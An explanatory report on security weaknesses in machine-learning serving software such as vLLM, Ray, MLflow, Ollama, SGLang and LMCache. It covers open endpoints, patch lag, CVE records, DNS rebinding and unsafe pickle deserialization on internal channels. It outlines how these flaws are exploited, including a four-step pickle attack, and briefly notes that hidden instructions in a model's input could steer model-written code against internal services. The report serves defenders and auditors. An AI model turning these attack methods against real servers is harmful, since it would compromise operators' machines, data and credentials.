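# Unauthenticated Endpoints and Unpatched Third-Party Components in Machine-Learning Serving Infrastructure

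## How machine-learning models are served and where access control and patching come in

Serving a machine-learning model means running it as a network service. A program loads the trained model, waits for requests and sends back the model's outputs. Large companies do this for the public, and university groups, small firms and hobbyists have done it too since free serving software and downloadable models became common. The program often accepts requests from anyone who can reach it over the network, without checking who is asking. It also often has published security flaws because nobody has installed the patches.

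Internet surveys have found both weaknesses. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, counted 320,102 publicly reachable services for running or using large language models in April 2025. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, examined 63,243 such services and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. They also labelled 529 published vulnerabilities by hand and found that 81.5% were traditional problems, such as faulty access control and injection, while the rest were specific to language models.

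### The path of a request

A question typed into a chat page passes through several programs before the user gets an answer. The page is the client, and it sends the request to an *endpoint*, a network address and path where a program accepts requests. The *serving stack* is all the software between the user and the stored model.

In many organisations, requests first reach a *gateway*, a program that passes them on to one or more models. LiteLLM, for example, gives applications a single endpoint for more than 100 model providers. The gateway holds each provider's API key (a long secret string that identifies the caller and usually determines who pays), so the applications don't need it. This makes the gateway a good target, because a thief who copies a provider's key can run up charges on the owner's account. The gateway also has a master key, which can create other keys, according to LiteLLM's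 *Virtual Keys*. LiteLLM's *Production rollout* instructs operators to keep the master key in a secret manager, away from the applications.

The next component is the *inference engine*, the program that loads the model and computes its outputs. The *Architecture Overview* for vLLM, a free and widely used engine, describes how vLLM divides the work. An API server process receives the web request, splits the text into tokens (the word fragments on which a model operates) and loads any accompanying images or video. It passes the result to an engine core, which decides the order of requests and manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from processing the same text twice. The engine core sends work to worker processes, one for each GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic. Each worker loads its share of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training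 produced.

With four GPUs this comes to six processes, and one eight-GPU arrangement has seventeen. *Architecture*, from the Stanford project mstar, describes much the same layout, with an API server, a coordinator and one worker per GPU. The user sees one address, but the processes behind it exchange messages over separate connections. When a model spans several machines, those connections run over the network, and an outsider may be able to reach them too.

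An intruder's gains depend on their level of access. Someone who can only send requests gets free computing time on expensive hardware. Someone who can read the engine's memory gets other people's prompts and answers. Someone who controls the whole machine gets the model's weights, which matter little if anyone can download the model but a great deal if a company trained it on private data. They also get any credentials the operator stored there, and these can spread further than the operator intended. vLLM's *Security* explains that some multi-machine set-ups copy nearly every environment variable from the main process to the workers. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and operators commonly keep cloud storage keys and download tokens in them.

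A tracking server and a job scheduler usually run alongside this path. A tracking server such as MLflow records training runs and keeps finished versions of models, or details of the storage that holds them. A scheduler such as Ray distributes work across a cluster. Ray is designed to run submitted code, so anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run programs on every machine in it. Users do not need access to either program. Wang and colleagues counted 124 vulnerabilities in eleven logging and operations projects, compared with 21 in nine model-serving projects. However, they took 348 of their 529 cases from a single bug-bounty site, so the gap may partly reflect where bounty hunters chose to look.

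### Who may ask, and from where

*Authentication* checks who is making a request, and *authorization* checks what that caller is allowed to do. Serving software usually authenticates callers with an API key that the client sends with each request. In Red Hat's packaged version of vLLM, a request with the right key gets the model's output, one with no key gets error 401 ("unauthorized"), and one with a wrong key gets error 403 ("forbidden"). LiteLLM adds authorization by giving each key its own budget, rate limit and list of permitted models. For example, a student's key might give access to only one small model and stop working after $20 of use.

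vLLM's own key is a blunter tool. Its developers warn that the key covers only some of the server's endpoints. Others respond without it, including one that pauses the model for everybody and one that gives the same access to the model as the protected endpoints do. The developers recommend a *reverse proxy*, a separate program that receives all outside traffic, checks it and passes on only what the operator has allowed.

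Network settings can also control access to a server. A computer has several network interfaces, and a program *binds* to those on which it listens for connections. The loopback interface, usually at 127.0.0.1, carries traffic only from the computer to itself. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, part of the manual for Intel's model server, describes a setting that binds the server only to this address, which suits local development and testing. A program that binds to all interfaces also accepts connections from the office network, and from the entire internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall blocks them.

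Leaving access control to the surrounding network is called the *trusted-network assumption*. It is reasonable as long as the server's surroundings do not change, but Hou and colleagues list containers and port forwarding among the things that invalidate it. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and it has its own loopback interface. If a server listens only on that interface, even the host machine cannot reach it. Operators therefore tend to have the server listen on all interfaces inside the container and forward a port from the host, which may expose the server to many more people than they intended.

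Sometimes an operator chooses a safe network setting but it has no effect. vLLM's developers intended one internal channel to be reachable only at a private address. According to *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, the underlying PyTorch library listened on all network interfaces regardless of the address the operator supplied. An attacker who reached the channel could take control of the server.

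A service is *exposed* if people can reach it from the public internet, whether or not it has a login. An *open endpoint* is an exposed endpoint that carries out requests without authentication. Hou and colleagues sent requests without credentials to samples of exposed services. About 80% of those running Ollama, an engine popular for personal use, responded (309 of 384), compared with under 3% of those running vLLM (10 of 362). The remaining vLLM services did not necessarily require a login, since a crashed server, a missing page or a program misidentified as vLLM would also have failed to respond.

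### Flaws, identifiers and scores

*Remote code execution* means that an outsider can run programs of their choice on a server, which is generally the worst outcome of a flaw. *Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) means tricking a server into sending requests to places that only it can reach. Models that accept pictures are prone to SSRF because the server may fetch the picture from an address that the user supplies. The image loader in LMDeploy, another inference engine, did not check whether that address was internal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attacker could use this flaw to reach internal networks and the cloud provider's metadata service, from which a rented machine can obtain its own credentials. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), attackers were exploiting the flaw within about 12 hours of the advisory.

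A *CVE* is the public identifier of a recorded vulnerability, and the record normally includes the affected versions and a severity score from 0 to 10. CVE-2026-48746, for instance, is a flaw that let callers use vLLM without its API key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), the record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the affected versions as 0.3.0 up to but not including 0.22.0, and the score as 9.1, or critical. According to the score components in OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), the attack works over a network, is simple, needs no account and no action by a victim, and has a high impact on confidentiality and availability. This base score describes the flaw in general and does not reflect whether outsiders can reach a particular server.

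### Software the operator did not write

A *third-party component* is any software that the operator did not write. For nearly every organisation that deploys a model, this includes the serving engine. vLLM began in a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and now has more than 2,000 contributors, according to its package page. A hospital or physics department that installs it has usually read none of the code and depends on the project for fixes. PyPI, the public index most people download vLLM from, states on the same page that it distributes packages and does not audit them.

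The engine also depends on other people's software. A *direct dependency* is a component that a program uses itself, and an *indirect dependency* is one that another component needs. vLLM uses OpenCV, an image library, which in turn uses FFmpeg, a collection of video software. In 2026 researchers showed that a flaw in the decoder for JPEG2000, an uncommon image format, let attackers run code remotely on vLLM servers with a malicious video. An operator who had never heard of JPEG2000 could still have been at risk. The attack also needed a leak in vLLM's error messages that revealed memory addresses. According to NixOS's *Nixpkgs security tracker*, the leak reduced the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about eight. The leak received a severity score of 9.8.

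*Patch lag* is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system. Some of it is due to neglect, but updating can also take work. Version 0.20.0 of vLLM required a newer PyTorch, which the release notes label a breaking change for the software environment, so operators who wanted that version's security fixes also had to deal with the disruption. A single update may not be enough either. vLLM's maintainers fixed an SSRF flaw in the code that fetches media, but according to NixOS, the checking code and the fetching code read web addresses differently, so the maintainers had to correct the fix in version 0.17.0. Occasionally, maintainers decide not to fix a flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* records that they left one unfixed in an older version of the engine because the repair was invasive and they expected few users to be affected. They told those users to stay on a secure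 network.

### A forgotten lab server

The following case is invented, but the versions and dates are real. In mid-May 2026 a doctoral student installs vLLM 0.21.0, released on 15 May (vLLM, 2026), on a lab workstation with four GPUs. The student binds the server to the loopback address and sets no API key, because only programs on the workstation can reach it. A week later a colleague at another university asks to try the model, so the student restarts the server on all network interfaces, still without a key. The workstation has a public address and the firewall lets the traffic through, so the colleague can use the model, and so can anyone else on the internet. The project ends, the student moves on to other work, and the machine runs untouched until mid-November.

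After the restart, any stranger who finds the address can run jobs on the lab's GPUs or pause the model while the colleague is using it. This can happen even if the software has no faults, so installing every update on the day of its release would not have prevented it.

Meanwhile, vLLM has continued to release security fixes. Version 0.22.0, which fixed the login flaw CVE-2026-48746, came out on 29 May, and GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), followed on 16 June. Version 0.24.0 fixed a flaw that, according to NixOS, let a single request hang a worker indefinitely. By early November the current version was 0.33.0. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists 25 advisories newer than the one for the login flaw. One of them concerns an arithmetic error that could put one user's output into another user's response. The lab's server will not have all 25 flaws, since some concern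 models or features it does not use and others may be in code newer than its version.

If the student had set an API key before giving the colleague access, it would have kept strangers away from the main endpoints, but not from those it didn't cover. The login flaw was already present in version 0.21.0 and was public from mid-June. The lab had 18 days to update between the release of the fix and GitLab's advisory. Because it did not, the server would still have been effectively open for the remaining five months, while everyone involved believed that its authentication worked.

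The damage is greater when the missing fix is for remote code execution. If the lab had been running a version from before 0.14.1, the server would still have had the memory leak used in the video attack. A stranger could have submitted the video through the open endpoint and taken control of the workstation, including its credentials, its files and its connection to the rest of the lab's network. A working login would have restricted the attack to people with a key. Updating the server would have prevented the takeover, though a stranger could still have used its computing time.

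An unpatched component can do harm even when no endpoint is open. Versions of vLLM from 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0 could run code from a tampered model repository while loading the model. NixOS notes that this happened before the server handled any request, so a lab that loaded such a model would have been compromised even if it had disconnected its server from the outside world. Only updating vLLM fixed the problem. For LMCache, an add-on that stores and shares the KV cache, no fixed version was available. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in October 2026 that outsiders could run code on LMCache's multiprocess server if it was bound to an address they could reach. Operators could protect themselves only by closing off that address.

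## Design documents and code: interfaces that run without authentication

LMCache's operators had to close off an address because no fix was available. Much serving software, however, accepts unauthenticated requests by design, and its developers state this in the manual. Manuals and source code are good evidence of what developers intended, so they help distinguish deliberate decisions from mistakes. They don't show how many operators follow the manual's advice, and a manual page can go out of date from one release to the next.

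*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that carelessness alone does not explain why so many of these servers are open. Developers assume a trusted network and leave operators to provide one, so an operator who connects the server to a wider network and does nothing else has an open endpoint. Ollama, MLflow, vLLM and Ray all rely on this assumption, but they differ in the optional protections they offer.

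### Ollama and MLflow

Ollama requires no authentication on its local API, the interface through which other programs use the models on a machine. The API keys it issues are only for the company's own cloud service. By default, the server listens only on the loopback address, so other machines cannot reach it. To share it, the operator changes one environment variable, OLLAMA_HOST, so that the server listens on all network interfaces. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that this is the documented way to serve several users, so an operator can expose the server by following the manual.

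Anyone who reaches an open Ollama server can list its models, run them and make it download others. Once the owner has signed in to the cloud service, Ollama automatically authenticates cloud requests, including those that arrive through the local API. A stranger could then presumably run cloud models at the owner's expense without credentials.

Companies that build on Ollama leave authentication to their own customers. Adobe's *Ollama- LLM configuration field reference* tells administrators that the integration uses no API key and that authentication depends on "your host, network, and how Ollama is exposed".

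MLflow also listens only on the loopback address by default, but it does have a login. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, the operator must install an extra package and start the server with a particular option to enable it. Without the login, any caller can read, change and delete the experiments and models on the server. MLflow can also store API keys for outside model providers, and the permissions that govern their use are part of the same optional login, so a server without it probably lets strangers run up charges on those keys.

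Servers usually become exposed when operators run them in containers. According to MLflow, a server running in Docker or in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, typically has to listen on all network interfaces, and the login stays off unless the operator adds it.

### vLLM

A vLLM server requires an API key from callers only if its operator has set one. The key protects only routes (the path part of an endpoint's address) that begin with certain prefixes. An earlier vLLM manual listed one prefix, /v1, and the developers have since added /v2, /inference and /cohere. These prefixes cover the ordinary routes for chat, text completion and speech transcription.

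Routes for classifying and scoring text are also unprotected. A caller without the key can cancel other people's requests and, on servers that generate text, update the model's weights, which could change how the model behaves. The weight route exists for reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly sends new weights to a running engine. Another open route returns the server's version number, which a caller can check against public lists of known vulnerabilities.

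vLLM's security manual is inconsistent about one route. It lists a text-generation route under /inference both among those that need the key and among the ways to get round it. The second entry is probably left over from the time when the key covered only /v1, but an operator would have to test the server or read the code to be sure.

Other interfaces never check the key. vLLM can accept requests through gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs, on a separate port with no authentication or encryption. This port is off by default, but when turned on it uses the same network address as the web server, so an operator who has already opened the web server to colleagues also opens the gRPC port to them. A development mode, also off by default, lets any caller run arbitrary methods on the engine. Plug-ins can add their own routes, which also lack authentication unless they fall under a protected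 prefix or the plug-in's author has added it.

vLLM's processes exchange messages through PyTorch, which accepts connections from anywhere without checks. PyTorch's developers left out authorization for performance reasons and built the message channels for internal use only. vLLM's developers call this behaviour "known and intentional" and tell operators to block the ports with a firewall.

People often open vLLM to the network by running it in a container, as they do with MLflow. Red Hat's start command publishes the server's port on the host machine. It also sets an API key, which the company describes as "basic protection" and not a complete security solution.

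### Ray

Ray is designed to run the code that callers submit. According to its security page, the dashboard, the job service and the client connection each give complete access to the cluster and the machines it runs on. A caller can submit code openly as a job or send Python objects that run code when the server rebuilds them. The page states that Ray does not distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit, a type of hidden malware. Ray also does not isolate one developer's work from another's, so teams that must be kept apart need separate clusters.

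The consequences can extend beyond the cluster. Bishop Fox (2023), a security company, tested a typical installation on Amazon's cloud and obtained the credentials that Ray uses to rent and manage machines. By default, these credentials gave full control over virtual machines and storage. The testers used this access to reconfigure an existing machine in the account so that it connected back to them with administrator rights.

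The Ray project makes a "platform provider" responsible for isolation. The platform provider supplies the computers and the network, and the "developer" writes the programs. Large organisations may have a separate team for each role, but in a university lab the same doctoral student may well fill both. Google Cloud tells customers who run Ray on its Kubernetes service to restrict access with network rules, because nothing checks who submits a job. Red Hat builds such restrictions into its own platform.

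Operators usually expose Ray by setting the dashboard to listen on all interfaces. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale, which maintains Ray, advises users to check cluster configurations, container images and installation templates for this setting. An operator may have copied it from one of these without noticing.

Whether Ray requires authentication by default depends on the version. Ray has supported token authentication, in which the whole cluster shares one secret, since version 2.52.0 (November 2025). According to Ray's token guide, version 2.59 turns it on by default for local clusters and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. In 2.59, a cluster that an operator starts by hand still runs without authentication if nobody has created a token, and Ray only logs a warning.

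*Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), which announced the feature, misleadingly describes it as "opt-out", which would mean that new clusters had it unless someone turned it off. Ray's design document, *Token Authentication*, lists the default as "disabled", and Saglam's 2026 article calls the feature opt-in. Operators who read only the announcement could have believed that their clusters were protected.

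### Four cases of missing or failed authentication

These designs leave a server without a working login in one of four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Case | Examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication exists | Ollama's local API; vLLM's gRPC port | Put a proxy that checks callers in front of the server, or restrict the network |
| Authentication exists but is off | MLflow without its login option; vLLM without a key; Ray from 2.52.0 until the default changed | Turn it on |
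| An example credential was left in place | MLflow's built-in administrator account; LiteLLM's example master key | Replace the credential |
| The check is flawed | vLLM's login flaw CVE-2026-48746; MLflow's job routes | Install a fixed version, or close the route |

MLflow has examples of the last three. When an operator first turns on the login, the server creates an administrator account whose name and password appear in the manual. MLflow recommends changing the password as soon as possible, but it doesn't limit login attempts, so a weak replacement adds little protection. The manual also includes a sample value for the secret that protects the server against forged form submissions. If an operator copies the sample, anyone can look up the server's secret.

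A flawed check is harder for the operator to notice. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* describes a group of MLflow job routes that stayed open even when the login was on and the main site showed a login page. If the operator had enabled job execution and approved at least one type of job, anyone on the network could submit and cancel jobs without credentials. Depending on what the approved jobs did, this could amount to remote code execution.

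Some products don't fit into one case. vLLM's developers document which routes the API key doesn't protect, so the gap is not a coding mistake, but an operator who hasn't read the manual is no better protected than one whose software has a flawed check. Ray had no token authentication before version 2.52.0. Bishop Fox found an optional mode in which programs identified themselves with certificates, but even in that mode an administrator could not give users different permissions.

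The distinction also affects measurement, because researchers who send requests without credentials will undercount the servers a stranger could use. They will find servers that have no authentication or have it turned off, but they will miss those that still use the manual's example password. They may also miss servers with a flawed check if they try only the main route.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

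CVE-2023-48022 identifies the missing login on Ray's job interface. Bishop Fox reported this problem and two others to Anyscale in August 2023. At about the same time, the researcher Bryce Bearchell submitted two reports about the missing login to a bug-bounty platform. The platform closed both reports because Anyscale regarded the behaviour as intended.

Anyscale published its reasoning in November 2023, in *Update on Ray CVEs*. The argument has three premises, the last of them implicit:

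- Ray's purpose is to run whatever code its users send.
- The security boundary lies outside the cluster, so anyone who can send a request to the dashboard is already inside it and entitled to run code.
- A flaw is a vulnerability only if it gives someone a power that they did not already have.

If all three hold, the missing login gives an attacker nothing new. Anyscale concluded that it was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". The company took a similar view of that month's other four reports and called them bugs, but it fixed them.

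Anyscale also had a practical objection: it feared that users would trust a built-in login too much and neglect to isolate their clusters. The concern was reasonable, since vLLM's developers have to warn operators not to rely on its partial key alone. Anyscale nevertheless promised in the same article to add a login as an extra layer of defence.

Those who list the missing login as a vulnerability accept that Ray is meant to run code, but dispute that anyone who can connect to it has permission to do so. Bishop Fox classified the problem as missing authentication for a critical function because the default configuration lets any system that can reach the dashboard run commands. It also noted that users had downloaded Ray's container image about five million times, which shows that Ray was popular but not that its users were exposing it.

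*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that users often deploy Ray without heeding the warning, and that attackers were taking over the resulting open clusters in campaigns it calls ShadowRay. A warning helps only the operators who read it and can act on it. One argument is that if developers can foresee that many people will connect a product to the internet, they should judge its safety under those conditions.

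The warning is also weaker evidence than Anyscale's position suggests. Bishop Fox recorded in December 2023 that Anyscale had updated its documentation to warn users about exposing Ray's services, so at least part of the warning was added after the report that Anyscale used it to answer.

The disagreement resumed when Ray added token authentication. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treated the default setting as a vulnerability and scored it 9.3, a narrower complaint than the one from 2023. Anyscale could no longer object that authentication was the wrong kind of protection for Ray, because it had built the feature and was recommending it.

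### A vulnerability with no version to install

Anyscale did not accept that there was anything to fix, so for two years operators had a critical CVE and no update that resolved it. The only effective measures were isolating the cluster or putting a separate login in front of it. Version 2.52.0 added token authentication, but operators who installed it still had to turn it on.

Security databases are built around affected and fixed versions, and they handled CVE-2023-48022 inconsistently. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 and includes Anyscale's objection in the description. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists a severity of 9.8 but marks the record as disputed. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025), an entry for the company's own products, has a blank fixed-version field.

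Some of the advice was wrong. Cybersecurity Help's *Missing Authorization in Ray* told readers to install updates from the vendor and listed 2.8.1 as the last affected version. An operator running 2.9.0 could have thought the problem was solved, although that version had no token either. The IT department of the University of California, San Francisco, was more accurate, telling its users in *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in the Anyscale Ray AI Framework* that no security updates existed.

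GitHub's entry in OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) covers every version up to 2.49.2 and lists no fixed version. GitHub did not review it until 30 September 2025, 22 months after publication. The delay mattered because GitHub automatically alerts software projects only about reviewed advisories. The listed range also ends before 2.52.0, so a tool that compares version numbers would treat any release between 2.49.2 and 2.52.0 as unaffected.

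A scanner that matched the CVE correctly would have raised the same critical alert for an isolated cluster as for one open to the internet, so operators could not have used the alert to tell whether their cluster was exposed. Those who had isolated their clusters had reason to dismiss it, and after two years without a fix, others may have begun dismissing it too.

### Browsers and compromised machines on a trusted network

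Anyscale's argument depends on everything inside the boundary being trustworthy. As Saglam explains, this in effect authorises every machine and service there to submit work to the cluster. But an ordinary office network contains browsers, which run code from untrusted websites, and sometimes a machine that an attacker already controls.

Ray itself had the browser problem, recorded as CVE-2025-62593. A developer who ran Ray on a laptop, reachable only from that laptop, could still lose control of the machine by visiting a malicious web page. Ray's developers had tried to prevent this by checking each request's User-Agent header, where browsers identify themselves, and rejecting requests in which it began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers normally do. But Firefox and Safari let a page's scripts change that header.

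The attacker also had to get past the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps one website from interfering with another, and did so with DNS rebinding. After the page loads, the attacker changes the DNS record that translates their site's name into an address so that it points to the visitor's own computer. The browser still treats the name as the same site, so it lets the page communicate with Ray, which runs the attacker's commands.

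Anyscale fixed the check in 2.52.0. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

This would hardly count as a vulnerability under Anyscale's 2023 definition, because the request came from a machine inside the boundary and Ray handled it as designed. Yet Anyscale published an advisory and a fix, and Saglam called CISA's listing accurate. The original header check also shows that Ray's developers did not, in practice, regard every local request as authorised. This is the weakest point in the developers' case, because the attack worked even when the operator had kept Ray off the network.

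MLflow was also vulnerable to DNS rebinding. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-14279* (2026) records that in versions up to 3.4.0 a malicious website could read, change and delete experiments through a user's browser. Since version 3.5.0, MLflow has checked the host name in each request, and by default it accepts only the local machine and private network addresses. This stops DNS rebinding because a rebound request still carries the attacker's host name. The check does not stop a compromised computer in the same office from connecting directly if the server listens on the network.

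A serving stack can itself run untrusted code inside the trusted network. vLLM has an optional tool that runs model-written code in a container. vLLM's developers warn that the container is not cut off from the network by default, so the code may be able to reach internal services, including PyTorch's unauthenticated channels. A user who hid instructions in the model's input could influence what that code does and so attack these services from inside the trusted network.

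A login protects well against the browser attack because a malicious page can neither read nor guess Ray's token. It also helps against a compromised machine that has no token, such as a printer, but less against a developer's laptop, where Ray stores the token as plain text. The token never expires. Ray also sends it over the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so an intruder who can watch the traffic may be able to copy it. Ray's development manual also assumes that a local machine has only one user or that all its users trust one another. Anyscale was therefore right that a login cannot replace isolation. Bishop Fox's complaint about permissions still stands, because anyone with the token can access the whole cluster.

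## Code audits: unsafe data loading on internal channels, copied between projects

Ray is designed to run the code that callers submit. Several other serving programs can run a stranger's code even though nobody intended it. Their processes exchange messages in a format that can contain instructions, and the receiving process carries out those instructions without checking who sent them. Security researchers found this flaw by reading source code, and they saw nearly the same few lines in several projects.

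### Why the processes exchange Python objects

When a model is too large for one GPU's memory, an engine splits it among several workers, which must constantly exchange messages to stay synchronized. Some operators also split the work by stage, an arrangement called *disaggregated serving*. The machines that process a prompt must then pass the resulting KV cache to the machines that generate the answer.

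Servers also share old caches. GPU memory is too small to keep every cache, so serving stacks also keep them in the host's memory and in a store that every GPU server can read (Subbarao, McGehee and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Valkey Large Object Module*). LMCache is one tool that manages these stores.

Developers write much of this software in Python, so the messages often contain Python objects, such as a user's request with its settings. A network carries only bytes, so the sender converts each object into bytes. The receiver then rebuilds the object from those bytes, a step called *deserialization*.

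### How reading a message can run code

JSON, a common text format, holds only plain data such as text, numbers and lists. To send a more complicated object as JSON, a developer has to write code that takes it apart and puts it back together. Pickle, a format built into Python, handles most objects without extra code. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, a pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the object along with the data, and Python carries out those instructions as it reads the file.

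An instruction in pickle data can name a function and the values to pass to it. Normally this function creates the object being loaded, but the sender can name other functions too, including one that starts another program. Whoever writes the data can therefore run programs on the computer that loads it.

The receiver can't protect itself by inspecting an object after pickle has rebuilt it, because any hidden instruction has already run by then. NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail* records that LMDeploy checked the type of certain messages from other machines only after pickle had rebuilt them.

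Pickle is safe enough when a program reads only files that it wrote itself. It becomes dangerous on a network channel without authentication. Many engines use ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and its Python version has a convenience function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. An attack on such a channel goes as follows:

1. The attacker connects to the port on which the channel listens, and the channel accepts the connection because it has no login.
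2. The attacker sends a message whose rebuilding instructions start a program.
3. The receiving process unpickles the message before checking anything else.
4. The attacker's program runs with the same rights as the serving software.

An API key on the web server does not protect such a channel.

### The ShadowMQ audit

Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, published the best-known audit of this problem in November 2025. The work began in 2024 with Llama Stack, Meta's framework for applications built on its Llama models. Oligo's researchers noticed that Llama Stack used ZeroMQ's convenience function on unauthenticated connections. They reported the flaw, now CVE-2024-50050, and Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024.

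The researchers then looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. They named the pattern ShadowMQ and recorded working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. Oligo has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious, but most of the affected projects confirmed the problem by changing their code.

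Oligo concluded that the flaw spread because developers copied code between projects, sometimes line for line. Its best evidence is that the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also traced the code in Max Server to vLLM and SGLang.

The evidence of copying is weaker for the other projects. Oligo doesn't cite a similar comment in TensorRT-LLM or Sarathi-Serve, and it doesn't show that anyone copied the code from Llama Stack. The Hacker News nevertheless called Meta's flaw the root cause, perhaps because Oligo found it first. Two developers who use ZeroMQ's convenience function will independently write almost the same line, so similar code alone is weak evidence of copying. Oligo notes that the documentation rarely warned about this function. Copying explains at least two of the six cases, and independent use of the unsafe function could explain the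 rest.

When a developer copies a file, later fixes to the original do not reach the copy unless somebody transfers them. A scanner that matches package names and versions will also miss the copy, because it looks for vLLM's flaw only in vLLM. In November 2025, six months after vLLM's flaw received a CVE, SGLang's developers had made only incomplete fixes, and the problem in SGLang had no CVE for a scanner to match.

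### What each project did about it

The table gives the latest recorded state of each flaw in Oligo's audit.

| Project | What the developers changed | Latest recorded state |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack (CVE-2024-50050) | Replaced pickle with JSON | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) | Made a new, unaffected engine the default | Old engine deliberately left unfixed; 0.10.0 listed as the patched version |
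| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | Added a check on who sent each message | Fixed in 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format | Fixed in 25.6 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes in 2025 | Later pickle flaws fixed in 0.5.10 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Nothing | Unpatched in November 2025 |

Meta and Modular made the most thorough repair by using a format that holds only data, so an attacker can't plant instructions in it. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret. The receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong, so someone without the secret can no longer use the channel. Pickle itself remains unsafe, however, and an intruder who obtained the secret could presumably still send harmful instructions.

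Oligo is only partly right to list vLLM's flaw as fixed. The maintainers chose to leave it in their older engine, V0. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and the newer V1 engine was unaffected, so the flaw remained for anyone who ran an older version or turned V0 back on. The text of vLLM's advisory (2025) says that there will be no fix, but its version field lists 0.10.0 as patched, probably because the developers had removed the affected code by then.

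vLLM's flaw was also harder to exploit than the general pattern suggests. The vulnerable code was in the secondary machines of a multi-machine installation, which connected to the primary machine and unpickled what it sent. An outsider couldn't simply connect to a secondary machine and send it a message. They had to take over the primary machine first, or get onto the local network and redirect its traffic. The main danger was that an attacker who controlled one machine could go on to control all of them.

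vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines, had a more exposed version of the same problem. Ecosyste.ms' *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* lists version 0.8.0 as the fix. The developers later published a second advisory, vLLM's *Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025), because another line in the same feature still unpickled messages, on channels that listened on every network interface. They fixed that line in version 0.8.5, so operators who had updated only to 0.8.0 were still vulnerable.

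### SGLang's repeated flaws

On 5 November 2025, the same month Oligo published its audit, SGLang's developers added code with the same weakness to the module that generates images and video. Orca Security discovered the flaw in February 2026 and found a similar one in the feature that passes data to the scheduler from an encoder, which processes inputs such as images. A different team within the project maintains that feature. Orca counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that unpickle data. Not all of them are vulnerable, since some may read only data that SGLang produced itself, but the developers would have to review each one.

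Both channels listened on every network interface. The image module had a setting for the channel's address, but the code ignored it, so setting it to the loopback address would have had no effect.

Orca reported the flaws to SGLang and CERT/CC on 4 February. CERT/CC contacted the maintainers directly on 17 February and later planned to ask CISA for help, but Orca says the maintainers never replied. CERT/CC then wrote a patch itself, which is unusual. The details became public on 12 March, before there was an official fix. By 7 April, CERT/CC's note listed version 0.5.10 as the solution.

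CERT/CC's proposed patch bound the image module's channel to the loopback address and replaced pickle with msgpack. To keep older components working, however, it fell back to pickle whenever msgpack could not read a message. Orca pointed out that an attacker's pickle message would fail the msgpack step and reach pickle anyway. Only the change of address therefore protected against outsiders, which Orca considered acceptable as a temporary measure.

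SGLang 0.5.10 also addressed a flaw in a script that replays crash records. The script unpickled the records from files, not from a network channel. An attacker could run code on an operator's machine by planting a file where the operator would load it, or by asking for help with a supposed crash.

Operators may have trouble confirming the fix by version number. CERT/CC lists 0.5.10 as the fixed version, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), a copy of the official record for the image-module flaw, lists it as the affected one. A scanner that relied on this entry could flag the fixed version and ignore the vulnerable ones.

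### LMCache and other later cases

LMCache's flaw, CVE-2026-105192, combines the same weaknesses. In multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that workers on other machines can use over ZeroMQ. The channel had no authentication, and one type of message contained pickled data. The Hacker News reported that the server unpickled this data while still reading the message, before checking its type. The server ran as root in the project's official container images, so an attacker would have had full rights inside the container.

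The code was in every release from 0.3.9 (October 2025) to 0.5.5. The security company JFrog published the flaw on 7 October 2026, when no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a vulnerability record dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as fixed. In that version, the developers replaced pickle with a form of msgpack that accepts only approved data types, and they stopped running the containers as root. Because the new version uses a different message format, operators probably have to update the cache server and all its workers together.

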